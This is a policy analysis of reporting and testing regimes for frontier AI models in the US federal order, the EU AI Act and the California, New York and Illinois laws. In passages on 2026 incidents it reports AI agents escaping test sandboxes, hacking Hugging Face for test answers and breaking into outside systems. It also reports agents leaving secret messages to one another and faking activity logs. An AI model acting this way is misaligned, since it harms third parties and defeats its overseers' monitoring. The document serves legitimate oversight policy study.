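| Timing | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before release, if the developer agrees |
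| Subject | National security risks | Cyber capabilities | Capabilities and risk of misuse |
| Who learns the result | Developer and federal agencies | NSA and partner agencies; developers "as appropriate" | Developer, British government, sometimes the public |

All three depend on a planned release, though a jump happens earlier. If a company uses a model internally for N days before giving it to partners, and gives the government a days of access before that, officials first see the model after

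N − a days, with a no greater than 30 under the order.

If a company keeps a model in-house for 150 days before releasing it, the government waits at least 120 days. The order sets no date for a model that the company never releases. Its provision on models under development could close the gap by letting a developer approach the NSA at any time, but this is voluntary, and the developer may have to guess where a classified threshold lies.

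Unreleased models can already affect the outside world. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 19 visa applications through a public website in August and one in May. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the Super Intelligence Force then declared that all AI companies must report and remedy such incidents. Its statement specified no penalty. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wants a stronger requirement, with powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into internal deployment.

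Developers have also promised to watch for dangerous capabilities during training. On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that committed their companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. It could help a company notice a jump sooner, but the reports go to the company's board, and in November the AP wrote that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

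Because the order focuses on hacking, it might also miss a model that could design a dangerous virus or automate much of AI research but scores below the cyber threshold. CAISI could still catch such a model under its broader agreements, if the developer is one of the five.

The order does not exclude foreign developers, but in practice they do not take part. A Chinese company, for example, is unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model. CAISI can test a foreign model once its developer has published it, but by then everyone else can use it too, so the results give no advance warning.

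### The case for voluntary, confidential testing

Supporters of the present system can point out that it is already in place. CAISI reached its agreements without waiting for Congress and could renegotiate them when the administration changed. A law might have taken years to pass and locked in a testing method that was outdated by the time the law took effect. NIST describes the new agreements as flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI.

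Cooperation may also produce better information than compulsion. A company that trusts its testers can lend them a model without safeguards, explain odd results and share its own suspicions, while a company under a legal duty may send only what the law requires, after legal review. This advantage shrinks when the same government issues unexplained orders. A small legal minimum could coexist with deeper voluntary work. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order's main fault is that it creates the framework for a workable regime without making it mandatory.

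There are good reasons to keep the results secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network would also show others how to do it. If a threshold were published, developers would know how to stay just below it, and adversaries might learn which abilities worry the NSA. Gathering companies' secrets in federal systems could also attract attackers, as with the old reporting duty, and the Congressional Research Service raises this risk about the order.

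None of this justifies keeping the framework secret. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The secrecy strengthens that objection. Officials could publish the framework, the number of models they had tested, and how long each developer had used its model before handing it over, without revealing any software flaws.

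## The European Union's notification and incident duties

The European Union requires by law much of what the United States stopped requiring in January 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, developers must notify the European Commission of very large models and report serious incidents involving them to the Commission's AI Office. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply.

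### How a model comes under the rules

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model becomes a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains that the level required for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that caused a capability jump would qualify by definition.

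The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Until it adds other criteria, the Commission interprets the Act as requiring developers to notify it only on the basis of training computation. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that outperformed every other model would legally be a systemic-risk model, but on the Commission's reading its developer would not have to notify the Commission.

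Besides pre-training, developers must include in the total any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and computation spent on generating private training data, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100. It can leave out tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which it distils a smaller one. In the earlier example of distillation, the developer would count the 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP it spent on writing the worked solutions and training on them, but not the computation used to train the larger model.

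The Commission treats all work on a model after its main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Once a model is above the threshold, its developer therefore does not have to send a second notice, even if further training greatly improves it.

### When a developer knows

Article 52 requires a notice "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the criterion or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition matters more for early warning because it can apply before a training run ends. The Commission concludes in the guidelines that a developer should estimate the total computation before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer knows the model will meet the criterion, and the two weeks begin. If it is below, the developer must keep monitoring its computation and notify the Commission once it can foresee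 crossing the threshold.

A company that plans months ahead should therefore send its notice before the run begins. One that finishes its estimate the day before training starts could send it almost two weeks into the run. The estimate also only needs to be accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly expected to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP could use 1.04 × 10^25 and discover only during training that it owed a notice.

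These are the European Commission's interpretations. Its *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also describes the duty as applying to models that a company is going to place on the EU market, so a developer that planned to keep a model in-house could argue that it had nothing to notify.

The notice can be very short. The Commission asks for the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer estimated it. It does not ask for start and end dates or expected capabilities, both of which Belfield wants companies to report. A developer has to supply more only if it wants to avoid the classification. It should then include actual or forecast test results, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's design and training data. The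 AI Office may therefore learn more about a model whose developer says it is not unusually capable than about one whose developer expects record performance.

The public may also learn something, because *Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, though it must protect trade secrets.

### Model reports and incident deadlines

Article 55 obliges the developer of a systemic-risk model to test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days for these models, but the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does. A developer that follows the chapter can use it to show that it complies with Article 55.

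Companies that sign the chapter must send the AI Office a model report before they place a systemic-risk model on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report covers the model's characteristics and how the developer assessed and reduced its risks. It is the first document in the process that has to address what the model can do. It must also describe any use of the model in developing other models, and outline how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months. That outline could give an early sign that AI systems were speeding up a company's research, although it only has to be high-level.

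The deadlines for a first report of an incident depend on the harm:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself elsewhere | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

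The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be long after the harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company must also look for incidents itself, for example in the press and in research papers, and give users a way to report them.

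The five-day deadline is useful for learning who has a model. Article 73, a separate part of the Act, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving AI in high-risk uses such as medical devices or recruitment. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists these deadlines as 2, 10 and 15 days, with no separate deadline for a security breach.

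It is less clear what a company has to report. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticises the Code for leaving the criteria for serious incidents open, which gives developers some leeway. A company might also fear that a report would count against it. To reduce that fear, the Commission has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. In any case, a capability jump is not an incident, so a model that found thousands of software flaws in a controlled test would not trigger any of these deadlines.

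Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Meta has not signed. It still has to follow Articles 52 and 55, but the deadlines in the table do not bind it, and it could disagree with the AI Office about how long "undue delay" is. The Commission expects companies that haven't signed to explain how their measures compare with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access. The Commission may also reduce a fine if a company follows the Code.

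### One model from plan to incident

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code settles its training plan on 11 January 2027. The run will take 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 50,000 chips, each doing an effective 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so it will last about 23 days. The developer meets every deadline on the last permitted day and reports only what is required.

| Date in 2027 | Event | What the AI Office holds |
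|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Developer estimates the total computation | Nothing |
| 18 January | Pre-training starts | Nothing |
| 25 January | Notice due | The figure 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP and how the developer estimated it |
| 10 February | Pre-training ends | The same |
| 15 March | Staff begin using the model and soon find that it can break into well-defended networks | The same |
| 3 May | Release in the EU | The model report as well |
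| 7 June | Thieves copy the model's weights | Nothing about the theft |
| 17 June | Developer discovers the theft | Nothing about the theft |
| 22 June | Initial incident report due | What happened, as far as the developer knows |
| 20 July | First update due | Progress of the investigation |
| 28 September | Final report due, if the developer resolved the incident on 30 July | The root cause and the corrective action |

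For 14 weeks, the AI Office has only one number and the method behind it. The model has the hacking ability for at least the last seven of those weeks. The reporting lag is 49 days from the start of internal use, and the warning time is zero because the model report arrives on the day of release. The White House learned of Mythos Preview within 33 days of the start of internal use, from a company that chose to brief it. In the theft case, officials find out 15 days after the thieves have the model, even though the developer reports the theft on time.

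The AI Office could do much better by asking questions. After a notice on 25 January, it knows which company to call, and the Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" during training. The office can also request information formally or evaluate a model itself. An official who asked in late March for the latest hacking results might have had them a month before the release. The notice is most valuable as a reason to ask, so its value depends on whether the AI Office has staff who can follow up every notice.

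### Models that stay inside the company

If the developer in the example never released its model, it would never have to submit the model report. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. The Act does not clearly state whether it covers internal models.

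Pistillo's best argument that the Act covers internal use relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Most duties for a general-purpose model begin when a company places it on the market. Duties for an AI system, which combines a model with software and tools, can begin when the company puts it into service, which the Act defines to include the company's own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, when a developer builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. Staff can do little with a bare model, so a model in serious internal use will nearly always be part of a system. Its developer would then have the same duties to the AI Office as it has for a public model.

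But the same recital excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Whether this exclusion covers AI research is debatable. A model that writes much of the code for a company's next commercial model seems essential to its products. The company could answer that it could still sell its current products without that research. I would be surprised if developers and the Commission agreed on this without going to court.

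Whether the Act applies also depends on where a model and its output are used. A company that lets only its American staff use a new model might still be covered if it passes the model's research results to a European office, because, as Pistillo points out, the Act also applies when people in the EU use a system's output. A developer with no European staff could keep both the model and its output out of the EU until release.

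The Act has two exemptions for research. One, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, since the Act treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish the two, he borrows from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. The AI counterpart might be a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception. A frontier model that helps to build its successor would not qualify, because it is used to develop a better product.

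Article 2(8) is the greater obstacle because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. On Pistillo's reading, the Act does not cover testing before internal use, but the duties can begin once staff start using the model, which would be 15 March in the example. If thieves had copied the weights during testing on 1 March, the developer could have argued that it owed no incident report.

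### The Commission's powers and first inquiries

The Commission could not penalize violations of these rules during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer that fails to send a notice under Article 52 can also be fined, and the Commission can still designate the model.

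The first cases concern two incidents from the summer of 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 31 July, officials said that the Commission was talking to both companies, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that, according to one official, the companies had informed the Commission of the incidents before they became public.

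Getting details took longer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The questions cover external evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

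On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission had not opened them as of 6 December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

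By then, more than four months had passed since officials confirmed the talks. Legal caution may explain part of the delay, since these would be the first cases of their kind. The AI Office also has a lot to do. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission wants to look for violations ranging from sexually explicit images to cyber threats against public infrastructure. If ten developers each sent four model reports a year, the office would have to assess one roughly every nine days, in addition to notices, incident updates and investigations. Outside specialists can help, but the Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that independent model evaluation was still developing. Notices are also hard to check. In its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission's research centre discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training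 runs.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Several lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over the incidents because they happened during testing, which Article 2(8) exempts. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission has a reasonable case that the duties apply before release if the developer later sells the model. The Act's preamble calls for developers to manage systemic risks along a model's "entire lifecycle", which the Commission counts from the start of pre-training. Under the Code, which both companies have signed, a developer should continue developing a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. These duties would mean little if they began on the day of release. The argument is harder to make for a model that the company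 never sells, and one of the two OpenAI models involved was unreleased. If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in the EU at the time, OpenAI could hardly describe its use as testing before market placement.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which may help the Commission. Neither company meant to test its model on strangers' computers. But the drafters evidently thought testing could safely be exempted as long as it stayed in the laboratory, and these tests did not stay there.

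The timing gives the companies another defence. The duties had applied since August 2025, but the incidents came before the Commission could enforce them. In the guidelines, the Commission promised to fine developers who were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026. A company that had fixed its test environments by that date could argue that it was compliant and should not be fined for the earlier incidents.

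A formal investigation would force the Commission to take a position on these questions, and if it imposed a fine, they would probably reach the Court of Justice. Until the court rules, a developer whose unreleased model escapes during testing has a respectable legal argument that it doesn't have to tell the AI Office anything.

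## California, New York and Illinois as substitutes for federal reporting

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so the escape of its models in July 2026 also tested California law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required frontier developers to report certain incidents to the state since 1 January 2026. Two other states have since passed similar laws: the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. Since the federal reporting duty ended in 2025, these have been the main American laws through which a government could learn of a dangerous model without relying on the developer's goodwill.

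### Companies and models under the laws

The core definitions are the same in all three states. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

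Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face a fine if they don't. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell yet could fail to report without risking a fine. The fines are small even for large developers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

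The laws also have the same weakness as other compute thresholds. The duty to report incidents does not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, because they took too little computation to train. California and Illinois merely encourage developers to report incidents involving such models. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on updating the definitions, but it can't change them itself.

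### Four kinds of critical safety incident

All three laws define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

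A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

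The condition about human oversight leaves a gap in the area that most alarmed governments in 2026. If criminals supervised a model throughout an attack on a power grid, the developer could argue that the attack was outside the definition, however much damage it did. A developer would also not have to report that thieves had copied an unreleased model until someone was hurt, whereas the EU's Code of Practice would require a report within five days of the developer learning of the theft.

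A capability jump alone does not trigger a report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Reaching such a threshold fits none of the four categories, so OpenAI could have withheld the finding without breaking the incident rules.

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is harmed, and its conditions are hard to meet. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies them to OpenAI's escaped models, which had hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to solve their task. The evidence of deception has grown since then. According to the San Francisco news site Mission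 Local, an independent report in late August found that the AI agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

Sources also disagree about whether the exception for tests applies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading, that the exception does not apply, seems closer to the text, because the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability.

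The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must answer difficult questions about deception and risk before it has to file a report, although the report is meant to help answer them. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

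If an incident qualifies, a developer has 15 days from discovering it to report it to California. New York allows 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline in these two states by leaving its investigation unfinished. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police rather than the office that normally receives AI reports.

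From January 2027, the shorter reporting deadlines in New York and Illinois may in practice replace California's. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it might not cover a model used only in a San Francisco office. The reporting section of the Illinois law has no such limit.

The report only has to give the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description and, in California and New York, whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials would still not know how hard it was for the models to escape, how the developer detected the breach, or whether earlier incidents should have alerted it.

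### Reports at release

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

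"Deploy" here means making the model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so the report can be due before a public launch. Early-access customers had Claude Mythos Preview by 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic published its system card. Whether Anthropic owed a report in March depends on the model's training computation and on whether those customers were mainly evaluating the model. A report on the day of deployment gives officials no advance warning, but they learn of the model no later than its first customers do.

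### What the internal-use summaries add

Large frontier developers must also send the state "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. They must do so every three months unless they are on a different schedule. These summaries are the only reports under the three laws that could tell officials about an unreleased model before something goes wrong. Their delay, counted from the start of internal use, has two parts:

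delay = days to complete the assessment + days until the next summary

Suppose a company takes 14 days to assess a new model and sends the state a summary every 92 days. If internal use is equally likely to start at any point in this cycle, the state receives the summary 14 to 106 days after internal use starts, or 60 days on average. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after internal use began. On these assumptions, the chance that a summary would arrive before an announcement made on that schedule is (42 − 14) ÷ 92, or about 30%.

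The summaries are more useful when a company keeps a model to itself for a long time. If it waits 150 days before releasing the model, the summary arrives at least 44 days before release. By comparison, the NSA gets at most 30 days of voluntary access under Executive Order 14409. If the company never releases the model, the quarterly summary may be the only compulsory report about it. In California, however, a developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by informing Cal OES in writing, whereas New York and Illinois require officials to agree to the change.

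The contents of these summaries may be a bigger problem than their timing. The risk from internal use depends on the developer's safeguards as well as on what the model can do, so a company with excellent security could honestly report a low risk from a model far ahead of all others. The summary does not have to include test scores. One based on Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos Preview under its own risk policy could have omitted hacking, the capability officials most needed to hear about.

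The laws also set no minimum standard for the assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment has an incentive to do fewer or less rigorous assessments. Large developers must publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess risks from internal use, and they can be fined for not following them. This limits the problem to some extent, but each company writes its own framework.

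From 2028, Illinois will also require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor can see unredacted documents and could discover that a company had skipped an assessment its framework required. The company must publish a summary of the findings and send a redacted report to the state within 30 days of receiving it. An annual audit is too slow to reveal a new jump, but it could make companies take the quarterly summaries more seriously.

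Arnold and Llerena note that METR and other evaluation organisations favour periodic reports over reports tied to a launch because periodic reports save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment before release. A state could keep the quarterly summaries and add a prompt notice for unexpected results. Arnold and Llerena suggest basing reports on the information most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, including signs of advanced capabilities in biology and hacking.

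New York may be able to do this without another law. The RAISE Act lets the new office adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could, for example, require developers to give notice within a week whenever a model scores far above its predecessor in internal tests. A developer might argue in court that such a rule went beyond the Act, but the Act's wording is broad.

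### Reports filed so far

No developer report filed under SB 53 appears to be public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. The law exempts both from public-records requests, so companies could have sent several without the public knowing.

State legislators don't seem to know much more. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law had been in force for seven months. According to Mission Local, it did not cover later disclosures either, including incidents at Anthropic and Meta and one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach,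 which could reveal far more than a short incident report would have.

Cal OES's April bulletin about Mythos Preview does not show whether the office had received a confidential summary about the model. If it had, officials would have had good reason to leave out the contents. The first annual report on incidents, due in 2027, may show how many incident reports Cal OES has reviewed, but it does not have to cover the internal-use summaries.

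### From a state office to Washington

None of the three laws requires a state office to forward a report to the federal government.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office that receives reports | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
| May it forward incident reports to federal officials? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
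| May it forward internal-use summaries? | Not on the list of reports it may forward | Yes | Not on the list of reports it may forward |
| First anonymised annual report | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Before forwarding an incident report, officials in California must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They must restrict internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Illinois has nearly identical rules. New York's office can send either kind of document to other government bodies at its discretion.

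Arnold and Llerena find the limits on sharing the summaries confusing, because assessments of internal models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security. The limits are sensible in that a summary might describe weaknesses in the protection of an unreleased model, and each additional copy gives thieves another target. But allowing an office to send summaries to one named federal agency over a secure connection would add little to that risk.

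Suppose a developer discovers a reportable incident on 1 February 2027 and reports it to California on 16 February, the last permitted day. A state official then has to recognise that it matters, weigh the risks of sharing it, and choose between CAISI, CISA, the NSA and other agencies. The law sets no deadline for these steps. If the official does not forward the report, the incident might next appear as an anonymous entry in the January 2028 annual report, which goes to the governor and legislature, not to the federal government.

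A developer can avoid this delay by contacting federal officials directly. OpenAI seems to have done so in July, when a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach. Federal officials might also learn of an incident from Europe. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

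Federal secrecy can also restrict what the states learn. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A secrecy clause in a classified testing contract could therefore prevent a developer from reporting to California, although a federal agency would probably already have the information.

### Federal equivalents and pre-emption

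California can let developers follow federal incident rules instead of its own. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and it is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares that it will follow the designated rules then satisfies California's incident-reporting section by complying with them. The federal rules do not have to require reports to California, so the state could lose its incident reports. The internal-use summaries would continue because a different section of the law requires them.

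New York has a similar clause but requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time they file it. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if the substitute also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

These clauses could give federal guidance legal force. Once a developer chooses to follow a designated document, failing to meet its standards violates state law. No federal document seems to qualify yet, but California could in principle enforce the Super Intelligence Force's October statement on incident reporting if federal officials turned it into detailed guidance.

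Congress could override the state laws. The president cannot repeal them by executive order, but he can pressure the states. The White House order of December 2025 sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Their draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. A safety group criticised the plan for doing too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version that would impose a duty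 of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December.

The effect on early warning would depend on what replaced the state laws. A government that can block an unsafe model has a strong reason to examine it first, so the Senate plan could give federal officials better information than the states now receive. But if Congress suspended the state reporting duties for three years without a federal replacement, each large developer could skip 12 quarterly summaries.

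### Can the states do the job?

The best case for the state laws is that they produce evidence while Congress remains undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom's administration released before he signed the law. *Trust but Verify* argues that California's experience can inform federal policy, but acknowledges that the state needs more capacity to assess models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of the writing group has since joined Cal OES, which should help slightly.

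State laws are more durable than the executive order behind the old federal duty, because a new president can revoke an executive order at once. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so their offices may have steadier funding than CAISI. Both states also require each large developer to name three contacts, which could save time when an official needs to ask about a new model. The old federal duty included advance notice of training runs, which neither state requires.

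Critics call the state laws a patchwork. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that parts of New York's law differ markedly from California's. Ro Khanna, a California congressman, told Mission Local that regulation would work better at the federal level. The complaint that a patchwork creates extra paperwork is fairly weak for incident reports, since the three states use the same definition of an incident and a developer could send nearly the same report to each.

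The lack of national-security expertise is a more serious problem. Arnold and Llerena write that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national-security matters. None of the three laws gives state officials security clearances or access to intelligence. If a company reported that its new model could find software flaws, an official in Sacramento could not compare that ability with the NSA's classified threshold, and might not know that a foreign intelligence service was trying to steal the model. Federal officials could put the report in context, but these laws give them no right to receive it.

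A short amendment could require each state office to send incident reports and internal-use summaries to a named federal agency within two days. This would cost little and make the states a much better substitute for federal reporting. The states would also have to require developers to report large capability gains promptly, before anyone is hurt, in order to give warning of a jump.

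## Briefings, personal contacts, insiders and the press

Anthropic briefed senior US officials about Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, apparently by choice. Officials also hear about unreleased models from former colleagues, worried employees and journalists. News can reach them this way within hours because nobody first has to work out whether a reporting duty applies, but only if the people involved are willing to talk.

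### Who asks for a briefing and who attends

Either a developer or the government can start a briefing. Anthropic approached the government about Mythos Preview. In June the White House was worried about OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models. Officials can ask only about a model they know or suspect exists, so they usually request a briefing later than the developer could have offered one.

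A company can also inform governments and the public at the same time. In its announcement about Astra, the model that had reached a critical cyber threshold, OpenAI wrote that it "will work with relevant government agencies" to test the model. It was also pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The announcement does not show whether any agency had heard about Astra before the public did.

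What the government learns from a briefing depends partly on who attends. The known audiences for the Mythos briefings were mostly senior officials and congressional staff. A Treasury secretary can summon the heads of the largest banks, but is unlikely to ask how many attempts the model needed or whether its safeguards were switched on. A tester from CAISI or the NSA would ask both questions. If only senior people attend, their staff may need days to find out what the company meant.

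### What companies have promised

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. One commitment concerned sharing information with governments and other companies, including about dangerous or emergent capabilities. The first seven companies' commitments applied to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which comes close to describing a capability jump. The commitments remained in place after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

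The White House created no mechanism for checking whether companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, both because of their testing agreements with CAISI. Every company belonged to a consortium set up by CAISI, but the researchers found no evidence that companies used it to give the government non-public information. By the same standard, Google and Microsoft would have earned the point in May 2026, when they signed testing agreements.

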